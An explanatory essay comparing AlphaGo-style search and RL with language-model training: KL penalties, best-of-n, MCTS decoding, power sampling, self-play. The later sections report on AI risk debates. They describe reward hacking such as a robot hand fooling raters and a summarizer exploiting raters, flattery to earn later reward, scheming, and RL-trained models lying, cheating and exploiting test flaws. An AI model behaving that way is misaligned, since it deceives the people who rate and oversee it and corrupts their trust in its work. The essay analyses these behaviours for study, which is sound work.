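| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A (a tie, so the highest prior) | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.05 | B | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.07 | B, then a reply to it | 0.2 |

B now has two visits and an average of 0.3. AlphaGo plays the most visited move when the search ends, so it would play B here, although the policy gave B a probability of only 25%.

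C might be the winning move, but the search hasn't tried it yet. If the averages of A and B stay where they are, C gets its first visit after roughly 50 simulations. If its prior were 0.005 instead of 0.05, that visit would come after about 3,700. A policy that is nearly certain about one move can therefore keep the search from finding a better one.

### AlphaGo's choice of policy

This helps to explain why AlphaGo's search worked better with the imitation policy's more varied suggestions than with the stronger RL policy's. The RL policy's narrower choice makes it stronger without search, when it has to pick a single move, but a policy that guides search only has to include the right move among its suggestions.

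For evaluation, however, Silver and colleagues found that a value network trained on the RL policy's games worked better in AlphaGo than one based on the imitation policy. A value network has to predict who wins when both sides play well, and a stronger player's games are better evidence of that. The search also improved when it averaged the value network with fast playouts, and this version won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two.

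### Search as a KL penalty

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the selection formula approximately solves a problem like the one in RLHF. The share of visits each move receives approaches the policy π that maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)-\lambda_N\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi),\qquad \lambda_N=\frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}$$

where N is the number of simulations so far and |A| is the number of legal moves. For large N, the penalty strength falls as 1/√N, so a hundred times as many simulations weaken the penalty about tenfold. A short search stays near the prior, and a long one relies on the values it has found.

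The solution is π(a) = λ_N P(a)/(α − Q(a)), where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the values of moves A, B and C settle at −0.2, 0.3 and 0. After 50 simulations, λ_N is 0.13 and the moves get probabilities of 17%, 81% and 2%. After 5,000 simulations, λ_N is 0.014 and B gets 98%.

The KL divergence here is forward, while RLHF's is reverse, so the search keeps returning to the policy's most probable move even after finding it weak. With the same values and λ = 0.13, RLHF's formula would give A only 6%.

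Grill and colleagues also found that visit counts express a policy crudely when simulations are few compared with the number of actions, and some moves never get a visit. This weakness matters for text. Their variant of AlphaZero computes the exact solution instead, and it beat the original on Atari games and continuous control tasks, most clearly in small searches.

AlphaZero uses its own latest network as the prior, so the penalty for departing from the prior doesn't keep its play close to human play. If the prior is instead a fixed policy trained on human games, the same search can play well and still resemble human players.

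### Chess and Go with a human prior

Jacob and colleagues tested this before applying piKL-hedge to Diplomacy. For chess they used the Maia networks, which imitate Lichess players at particular ratings. For Go they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. They ran search with each network, using 50 simulations per move, and measured how often it chose the human player's move for several values of c. Standard errors are about 0.1 points.

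| Network and players predicted | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

With a suitable c, search made every network better at predicting human moves. At c = 0.5 the prior had too little weight, and all four networks predicted worse than they did without search. The gains in prediction were small, but search also made play much stronger. Most values of c improved both prediction and results, and with some of them search won more than 90% of 1,000 games against the network without search. Both sides sampled their moves, so part of that margin probably comes from search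 filtering out the unlikely blunders that sampling lets through.

The best value of c was lower for stronger players, and search helped more in predicting them. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan further ahead and notice smaller differences between moves. They didn't test the agents against people, so there is only indirect evidence that search would bring the Maia networks up to the level of the players they imitate.

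### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest equivalent for text is best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n complete answers. It is a search that branches only once, at the start of the answer.

There is a limit on how far this can move the output from the reference policy. Let u be the share of the reference model's answers that score below the chosen one. The best of n samples has a u with density n·u^(n−1), while an ordinary sample has density 1. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio gives

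$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. The divergence can be lower because real answers can repeat or tie. The bound is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 1.8 for n = 16. Reaching a divergence of D takes roughly e^(D+1) samples for every answer a user requests, whereas RL does its extra computation once, during training.

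*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, in an idealized limit, best-of-n approximately matches the best KL-limited policy if n grows exponentially with the allowed divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a method that gets closer to the best policy for ordinary values of n, by choosing among the samples at random with probabilities proportional to e^(r/λ). The method's distance from the best policy under a KL penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the earlier three-option example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the paper's bound on that distance with 16 samples is 0.04 nats at λ = 1 but 0.68 at λ = 0.25, so staying close takes many more samples when λ is smaller and the penalty is weaker.

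Best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it was, whereas RL with rewards between 0 and 1 can multiply a probability by up to e^(1/λ), which is about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, works out what this means for pass rates. If the base model passes with probability q, the best penalized policy passes with probability p, where

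$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\frac{1}{\lambda}$$

For q = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, p is 96%, while best-of-16 with a perfect judge succeeds 1.6% of the time. Training often won't reach 96%, because eight samples with a success rate of 0.001 contain no success 99% of the time. An imperfect judge can make best-of-n look worse than it is. In the image study, every judge based on object detection accepted far fewer of the correct best-of-16 images than of the correct RL images.

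### Value-guided decoding

Best-of-n scores only finished answers, whereas AlphaGo evaluated unfinished games. The value model from RLHF training can evaluate unfinished text too, but developers usually discard it. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) kept it in *Don't throw away your value model!* and ran MCTS to choose each token. The PPO policy supplies priors for the most likely next tokens, the value model scores each new partial text, and the method samples the next token with probability proportional to a power of its visit count.

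Standard MCTS gives untried actions a value of zero, but the penalized rewards here could be in the tens, so the prior's bonus was too small to make the search explore. Starting each untried token at its parent's value fixed this.

Their clearest gains were in steering the sentiment of a continuation, using 50 simulations per token. The table shows how often the text had the desired sentiment.

| Method | Positive | Negative |
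|---|---|---|
| PPO policy alone | 52% | 65% |
| Best of 50 samples | 51% | 66% |
| PPO policy with MCTS | 87% | 91% |

Best-of-50 is a suspiciously weak baseline. If half of a policy's answers are positive, a competent judge should usually find a positive one among 50, unless nearly all the answers to a given prompt are alike. The judge here was the value model, which was trained to predict reward from partial text, so the comparison is little evidence of how best-of-n would perform with a good scorer. Human raters also found the steered text less relevant to the prompt, and less fluent when the target was negative sentiment. On a more typical task, helpful and harmless chat, the average reward rose only from 1.72 to 1.75, and the win rate in human evaluation rose by five points.

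Replacing the value model with the reward model made the search worse. This agrees with AlphaGo's result that the best evaluator comes from the RL policy, since the value model had learned to predict how the RL policy's partial texts would turn out.

### The Consensus Game

piKL itself has also been a way to choose answers. A language model can answer a question by giving probabilities to possible answers, or by judging whether a proposed answer is correct, and the two often disagree. In *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023), these become two players:

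1. A coin flip tells the generator whether to give a correct or an incorrect answer.
2. The generator picks an answer from a fixed list.
3. The discriminator sees the answer, but not the coin, and guesses which kind it is. Both players score 1 if the guess is right.
4. The players adjust to each other over 5,000 rounds of piKL updates, with a KL penalty (λ = 0.1) for moving away from the language model's original probabilities. The method then ranks the answers by either player's final policy.

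Without the penalty, the players could agree on a code in which "Nairobi" stands for the correct birthplace of Barack Obama and "Honolulu" for an incorrect one. Two Diplomacy allies can settle on the wrong province for the same reason, and the original probabilities solve both problems in the same way. Suppose the generator prefers Nairobi by 55% to 45%, but the discriminator gives Honolulu an 80% probability of being correct and Nairobi 40%. The generator's best reply then gives Honolulu a probability of 86%.

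With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, accuracy on a set of hard science questions rose from 47.3% with ordinary ranking to 58.3% with the game. A much simpler reweighting of the generator's probabilities reached 56.5%, so most of the gain didn't require the game. On grade-school mathematics, the method scored 15.1% against 14.7% for a majority vote over the same sampled solutions, a difference within the noise. The game can only reconcile two judgments from the same model, so it can't help when both are wrong.

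### Sampling from a sharpened base model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, used no reward model, training or answer checker. They sampled from the *power distribution*, which raises the base model's probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescales. Since

$$p(y)^{\alpha}=p(y)\,e^{(\alpha-1)\log p(y)}$$

this is the best policy under a KL penalty when the reward is the model's own log-probability for the answer and λ = 1/(α − 1). They used α = 4, which corresponds to λ = 1/3.

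Lowering the sampling temperature sharpens each token's distribution separately, whereas the power distribution sharpens the distribution over whole responses. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) illustrates the difference with a model that begins by guessing 60% of the time and by planning 40% of the time. Suppose guessing leads to two equally likely answers, at 30% each, and planning always leads to one. At α = 4, low-temperature sampling chooses planning 16% of the time, because the 0.4 for planning is weighted against the combined 0.6 for guessing. Sampling from the power distribution chooses planning 61% of the time, because the 0.4 is weighted against two separate answers at 0.3 each.

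There are too many possible answers to add up the powers of their probabilities, so Karan and Du used a standard approximation called Metropolis–Hastings. The program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It keeps or rejects the new version by comparing the two versions' probabilities, with a correction for how likely each was to be proposed. It repeats the rewriting and comparison ten times before starting the next block.

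For the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the percentages of problems solved in one attempt were:

| Method | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Graduate science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| RL on mathematics problems | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Low temperature alone gave most of the gain. Power sampling beat RL in programming by 6 of 164 problems, and the RL run hadn't trained on programming. Karan and Du also report a lead of nearly 60 points over RL for another model, Phi-3.5-mini, but RL had lowered that model's programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so the comparison is with a failed run. Their result on variety is stronger. Given several attempts per problem on MATH-500, power sampling beat the RL-trained model and eventually matched the base model, so it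 gained accuracy without losing coverage.

The method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sample Where You Struggle* that much of this is wasted, because the sampler picks rewriting positions at random, while the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few uncertain tokens. Their version concentrates the rewriting on those tokens.

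Power sampling gets all its information from the base model, so it favors answers to which the model assigns high probability, whether or not they are right. This works on problems where the model's most probable complete answers tend to be correct, but it would presumably make widespread misconceptions more common in the output.

### Do base models make better proposers?

AlphaGo's result suggests that a base model should write the candidates and an RL-trained model should help judge them. A direct test would run the same search with the same value model and change only the prior. Liu and colleagues used the RL-trained policy throughout, so their experiments don't show which prior is better. They found that flattening that policy's probabilities improved both success and variety in the search but made the text somewhat less fluent. This suggests that RL had made the policy too narrow to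 propose good candidates.

Most other evidence comes from pass@k, which is best-of-k with a perfect judge. Yue and colleagues found that the base model did better than the RL-trained model when given tens or hundreds of attempts. Other comparisons favored the RL-trained model. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter RL-trained model stayed about ten points ahead of its starting model on recent programming problems at every k up to 1,024, which is good evidence that RL doesn't always narrow coverage.

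The starting model in that case had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so it corresponds to a model after SFT rather than a plain base model. Yet *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL after SFT raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32 on grade-school mathematics, while RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both. The effect of RL on proposals therefore seems to depend on the model, the data and the length of training.

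Some of the apparent loss or gain in coverage may also come from how the experimenters sampled. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared Qwen3-4B with an RL-trained version of it. With more samples at one temperature, the starting model never quite caught up with the RL-trained one. When the samples covered several temperatures, each model failed on three problems, and two of those were the same for both.

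Real judges make mistakes, which favors the RL-trained model. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. If the base model is right 10% of the time, only 53% of its accepted answers are correct, compared with 91% for an RL-trained model that is right half the time. A base model is the better proposer only when the judge is reliable and there is enough computation for many attempts, and AlphaGo had both.

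Developers could also train a model to propose good candidates. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) studies RL that rewards the best of K samples. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@K by about K(1 − p)^(K−1) times that increase. With K = 8, this factor is about 7 for a problem the model solves 2% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time, so training concentrates on problems the model rarely solves.

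### Why tree search has mattered less in text

The most obvious obstacle is the amount of computation required. Liu and colleagues estimate that their method is about 2S times slower than ordinary generation, where S is the number of simulations per token, before savings from reusing parts of the tree. At their setting, that is 100 times slower. A Go program makes perhaps 150 moves in a game and can spend seconds on each, while one answer from a language model can run to thousands of tokens.

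Text also branches far more than board games do. With 50 simulations, a search can visit at most 50 of the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA's vocabulary, and Liu and colleagues considered only the 50 most likely. AlphaGo Zero strengthened its network by training it on visit counts, but they doubt that counts spread so thinly would be a useful training target. Most of the search is also wasted, because few tokens decide whether an answer is right. A program could search only at those tokens if it could find them with little compute. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict from the base model alone where an RL-trained model would choose differently, but they warn that one of their two measures overstates how well this works, because it counts nearly every position where the base model sampled an unlikely token.

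Search in Go and search over text differ most in the signal at the end. A Go playout ends with a real winner, so more simulations tend to correct errors in the value network. A search over chat answers ends with a reward model's score, and searching harder also finds the answers that the reward model overrates, as Gao and colleagues measured for best-of-n. Unit tests and known answers are more exact, but they apply only to complete solutions. Formal proof is closer to Go, because a computer can check each step. For most other text, generating several whole answers and choosing among them avoids having to judge unfinished ones.

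## Where the comparison breaks down

Every simulated game of Go ends with a winner, but most text has no equivalent outcome. Language models also differ from game agents in what they imitate, which reference policy the KL penalty keeps them close to, how long their episodes last, and what they train against. Some of these differences have shrunk since 2024, but the difference in reference policy has grown.

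### What the imitation stage copies

AlphaGo and AlphaStar each learned from people trying to win a single game. A pretrained language model learns from people who wrote for many purposes, such as explaining, selling, joking and filling in forms. Lambert gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B before any post-training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. A comparable game database would contain unlabeled records of Go mixed with other games played on the same board.

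A pretrained language model imitates many kinds of writing, and post-training has to select one of them. A Go network trained to imitate human games doesn't need this step because it already plays Go. Some of the gain in usefulness after SFT or RLHF comes from this selection, so the gain isn't equivalent to the Elo points that self-play added in games.

Pretraining also supplies most of a language model's ability. Paul Christiano, who worked on the 2017 Atari experiments with human preferences, judged in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF. He was writing before RLVR. In June 2025, Byrnes made a stronger version of the argument in *Foom & Doom 2*. He guessed at the probability that a model would produce a correct answer to a request for a difficult proof:

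| Stage | Probability of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After RLHF | 1% |
| After RLVR | 30% |

On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5 powers of ten, or 95% of the gain. Byrnes puts the share at 99%, but all these figures are illustrative. The scale also overstates pretraining's importance, because many of those 47 powers of ten come from learning to write legible text. Post-training multiplies the chance of success by about 300, which can make a useless system useful.

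A long RL run can make a language model worse at skills the reward doesn't cover. InstructGPT, for example, got worse at translation and reading comprehension. A Go network has no other skills to forget, so self-play could overwrite what it learned from human games without much loss.

The gap has narrowed since 2024, as developers have devoted more of their compute to RL, but probably by less than the increase in compute suggests. A right-or-wrong check gives at most one bit per episode, however long the episode is, while each token of pretraining text can give up to 15 bits if the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Byrnes similarly argues that most RLVR compute goes into generating attempts and relatively little into changing the weights.

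### What the reference policy represents

In Diplomacy, the reference policy is a model of human players, and researchers can check it by counting how many human moves it predicts. In RLHF, the reference policy is usually the SFT model. InstructGPT's SFT model did imitate people, but only about 40 contractors writing in an assigned role.

Later SFT models often imitate other language models. According to Lambert, human-written datasets with as few as 10,000 examples gave the best results soon after ChatGPT's release, but large synthetic datasets now work best on most tasks. The Allen Institute's Tülu 3 learned from about a million examples, most of them generated by models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

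A KL penalty toward a reference model that doesn't behave like people can push a policy away from human behavior. Suppose people use some stock phrase in one answer out of 1,000, and the reference model uses it in one out of five. A policy that used the phrase as often as the reference model would incur no penalty, while one that used it as rarely as people do would incur a penalty of about 0.22 nats. The Diplomacy result that a penalty makes an agent easier for people to work with therefore doesn't automatically carry over to language models, because it depends on how closely the reference policy matches human behavior.

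RLHF's reference policy also differs from piKL's in that it doesn't predict what the other party will do. One reason is that developers exclude the user's messages from the SFT objective, so SFT trains the model only to write replies.

This difference has widened since 2024. Many recipes dropped the penalty, and some now end with a stage in which the model imitates RL-trained specialist models instead of people. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The behavior imitated in that last stage therefore comes partly from RL and reflects what people do only indirectly.

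### The length of an episode

In classic RLHF, the episode ends after one reply, which has no effect on the next prompt. Lambert compares this to a bandit problem, in which each choice earns a reward and does not affect later ones. The text changes with every token, but only because the model adds to it, and the environment never responds. A StarCraft agent, by contrast, makes thousands of decisions, and its opponent reacts to them.

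The length of the episode determines which strategies training can reward. Suppose a model can give a good answer that scores 0.6 and leads to a second answer that also scores 0.6. Or it can flatter the user, which scores 0.4 but makes the user easier to please, so the next answer scores 0.9. Training on single replies favors the good answer, but training on the whole conversation favors flattery because its total is 1.3 rather than 1.2. Classic RLHF scores single replies, so it can teach a model to please a rater once, but it doesn't reward setting up a later advantage, which is most of what a strong StarCraft player does.

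Lambert's list of differences between standard RL and RLHF overstates the gap for AlphaStar. He describes standard RL as starting from random weights and discounting later rewards, but AlphaStar, like most RLHF, started from imitation and did not discount later rewards.

The difference in episode structure has narrowed more than any other since 2024. When a coding agent runs a command, the output becomes part of what it sees next, and an early mistake can ruin the rest of the attempt. AlphaStar's experience with exploration and outdated samples is therefore much more relevant to these agents than it was to InstructGPT, although they don't face an opponent as AlphaStar did.

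### Self-play without a game

Self-play in Go provides an opponent of about the right strength, and the rules decide the result even in games unlike any that people have played, so every game can give the network new information. A language model that writes its own questions and grades its own answers gets no such outside information. It can become more consistent, or faster at reaching conclusions it would have reached anyway, but it can't detect errors it makes consistently.

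*KnowRL* (2025) rewards a model for agreement among several of its judgments of tasks it generated itself. The aim is to teach the model which tasks it can do. Agreement is a reasonable signal for that, but a poor one for whether an answer is true. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* takes a separate reward function as an input and measures the KL divergence from a fixed copy of the starting model. It can generate new questions, but the quality of its training still depends on that reward function.

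Code gives self-play an outside check. In the *Absolute Zero* system of Zhao and colleagues, every task comes from a program, an input and the resulting output. For example, a program might sort a list and remove duplicates, turning 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The model has to work out whichever part is missing:

- Deduction: predict the output from the program and the input.
- Abduction: find an input that gives the stated output.
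- Induction: write a program that fits the examples.

When the model proposes a task, its reward is one minus the share of its own attempts that solve the task, or zero if all or none of them do. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the reward is 0.875, and if six succeed, it is 0.25. Go agents get a similar level of difficulty automatically because their opponent improves as they do.

Training on these coding puzzles raised average mathematics scores by 10.9 points for a general 7-billion-parameter model and by 15.2 for a version specialized in code. Ordinary RLVR on code raised the mathematics scores of specialized coding models by only 0.65 points on average. Larger models gained more, with coding models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points across the benchmarks. Without using human-written problems, the system beat earlier models trained on them by a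 small margin, 1.8 points on average. A version built on Llama 3.1 8B sometimes wrote reasoning that Zhao and colleagues considered a safety concern, so practicing on self-made puzzles doesn't guarantee good behavior.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, ran the pass@k test on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter coding models to find out where the gains came from. The self-play models did better than the base models with a few attempts per problem and worse with many, but the difference at many attempts wasn't statistically significant, so self-play may preserve coverage better than ordinary RLVR. The proposer wrote harder questions as training went on, but the models' outputs still became less varied. Changing the proposer's reward to favor tasks that the solver gets right half the time lowered final accuracy by 2%.

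Chae and colleagues also argue, correctly, that self-play can't make a model produce solutions to which the base model gives zero probability. But AlphaStar improved greatly under the same limit, so a more likely reason for the modest gains is that harder puzzles aren't necessarily better for training. The purpose of Go training is to beat stronger players, whereas learning to trace a program made harder by twenty pointless steps may not help with anything else.

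Other experiments give the model an adversary. *SPIRAL* (2025) has language models play zero-sum text games against themselves, on the theory that the reasoning carries over to other tasks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) applies self-play to safety. In its tests, a 3-billion-parameter model's score on an instruction-following benchmark fell from 63.4% to 44.1%, while its scores on science and general knowledge hardly changed. Training only the defending side caused nearly the same drop, to 43.8%, so the opponent wasn't responsible. Adding supervised fine-tuning raised the score to 54.9%. The score of a variant without written reasoning fell only to 62.0%.

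The lack of an opponent has become less of an obstacle in code, where a computer can check tasks that the model invents. For most other kinds of text, developers can generate unlimited questions but can't reliably judge the answers at the same scale.

### What counts as winning

Go players can disagree about whether a move was good but not about who won, whereas no final result settles whether an essay or a piece of advice succeeded. In the August 2024 post that Willison excerpted, Karpathy also wrote that nobody had convincingly achieved "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain at production scale. Since then, RLVR has changed that only for tasks where a program can check the answer.

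In Go, a move that no expert understands still earns full reward if it wins the game. When a human or model judges a language model's answers, an answer that is better in ways the judge can't recognize earns no more than one that looks equally good. Superhuman play in Go is therefore reasonable evidence about what RL might do for formal proofs, which a program can check, but weak evidence about what it might do for political advice.

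One response is to help the judge through debate, in which models argue against each other and the judge decides who made the better case. This turns an open question into something like a two-player game. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* proposes using debate to make language models' judgments more accurate during training. People would design the rules and audit the results rather than score the answers themselves. But the winner is whoever convinces the judge, so the method's value depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones.

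### AlphaGo with people in the loop

People are the judges in Karpathy's thought experiment and the opponents in one from Byrnes, which came up in the comments on a 2024 post by the researcher Alex Turner, *Many arguments for AI x risk are wrong*. Turner argued that reward in RL is a tool for adjusting the size of updates to a network, and that RL does not typically create a system that seeks reward. He found it implausible that scaling up pretraining and adding "light RLHF" would produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well in order to pursue hidden goals later. He excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents.

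A commenter objected that parents also raise children with something like pretraining and light RLHF, and children often scheme. Byrnes answered that children learn by RL from a reward function that evolution built into their brains, and that parents are only part of the child's environment. He compared parents to people hired online to play Go against a version of AlphaZero that had no self-play and learned only from those games. The players would affect what the program learned, but it wouldn't imitate them, follow their advice or do what they wanted. It would learn to exploit weaknesses in their play.

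When asked how this differed from RLHF, Byrnes pointed to who controls the reward. A rater who wants a behavior can choose the answer that shows more of it. A hired Go player who wants the program to play in a certain style would have to wait for it to do so and then lose on purpose. Losing wouldn't work as a signal if the program was already certain to win. It would also be hard to lose by the right amount when the program came close to the desired behavior, or to reward a style that takes a whole game to show. The commenter who had raised the comparison with children accepted the distinction.

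Control over the reward doesn't stop a learner from exploiting the people who give it. In early work on learning from human ratings, a simulated robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball so that it appeared to raters to be grasping it. That agent had no human behavior to start from, which fits Byrnes's view, but Ziegler's pretrained summarizer also exploited its raters, by copying sentences they could quickly check. Pretraining makes the likely exploits more familiar, because they are things people write. It could also make them more effective, since a model that has read a lot about people has a better idea of what will persuade them.

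Another reply to Turner attributed most exploitation of rewards, such as the circling boat, to online learning, in which the agent learns from its own behavior as it goes. It described training on a fixed dataset as surprisingly robust. But InstructGPT learned from its own samples, as the boat did from its own behavior. DPO, which can train on fixed data, has also shown overoptimization.

The commenters also disagreed about whether AlphaZero pursues reward. Turner said that it relies on a learned evaluation of positions, which was shaped by past rewards but isn't the same as winning. A critic replied that, with enough search, AlphaZero reaches the true results of the game, so its choices do maximize reward. The critic is right about unlimited search, but KataGo's blind spot supports Turner in practice, since searching 10 million positions per move didn't correct its mistaken evaluation.

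The phrase "light RLHF" matters most for current models. One commenter defined it as training that steers a model without teaching it anything qualitatively new, and already doubted that the training of GPT-4 or Claude 3 fit that description. Another asked Turner about training an AI for a very long time on outcomes in rich environments. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because "you train for agency, you might well get agency", though he didn't think it would lead to disaster by default. Training on agentic tasks since 2025 looks much more like what the second commenter described than like the training of the systems Turner was defending.

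In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that RLHF rewards behavior that looks nice and can't distinguish sincere niceness from the kind that precedes a betrayal. It therefore leaves the ratio of sincere to treacherous niceness as pretraining set it, and that ratio is good because most nice behavior in human writing is sincere. RLVR rewards success by any means, which he expects to worsen the ratio. His evidence in 2025 was mainly reports from heavy users that reasoning models lied and cheated more than their predecessors. Anthropic's finding that learned cheating can spread to other misbehavior is stronger support, though Anthropic had chosen tasks that were open to cheating.

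Even so, Byrnes told the podcast host Liron in early 2026 (*Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*) that language models still get most of their power from imitation, with a little RLVR added. He cited a finding that a base model usually reaches an RL-trained model's answer within about a thousand attempts. Picking one option out of a thousand takes about ten bits, and he credits pretraining with hundreds or thousands. He thinks AI companies have learned to limit the damage from RLVR, but he expects models' niceness to fade if developers keep changing a model's weights according to results for long enough that it develops knowledge no human text contains.

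Ten bits is a small share of what a model learns, but it is enough to make a behavior that appears once in a thousand attempts the usual one. If pretraining leaves deception at that frequency and RL happens to reward it, having learned mostly from human data won't prevent the model from becoming routinely deceptive. Learning from human data does limit which behaviors are common enough for RL to find, but this protection weakens as runs get longer.

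Agentic training has therefore moved language models closer to Byrnes's Go program, but with computers and automatic checks in place of the hired players. The weaknesses these models learn to exploit are mostly flaws in tests. Training on long conversations with real people, with the reward at the end, would be much closer to his example, because the model could earn more reward by changing how those people respond.
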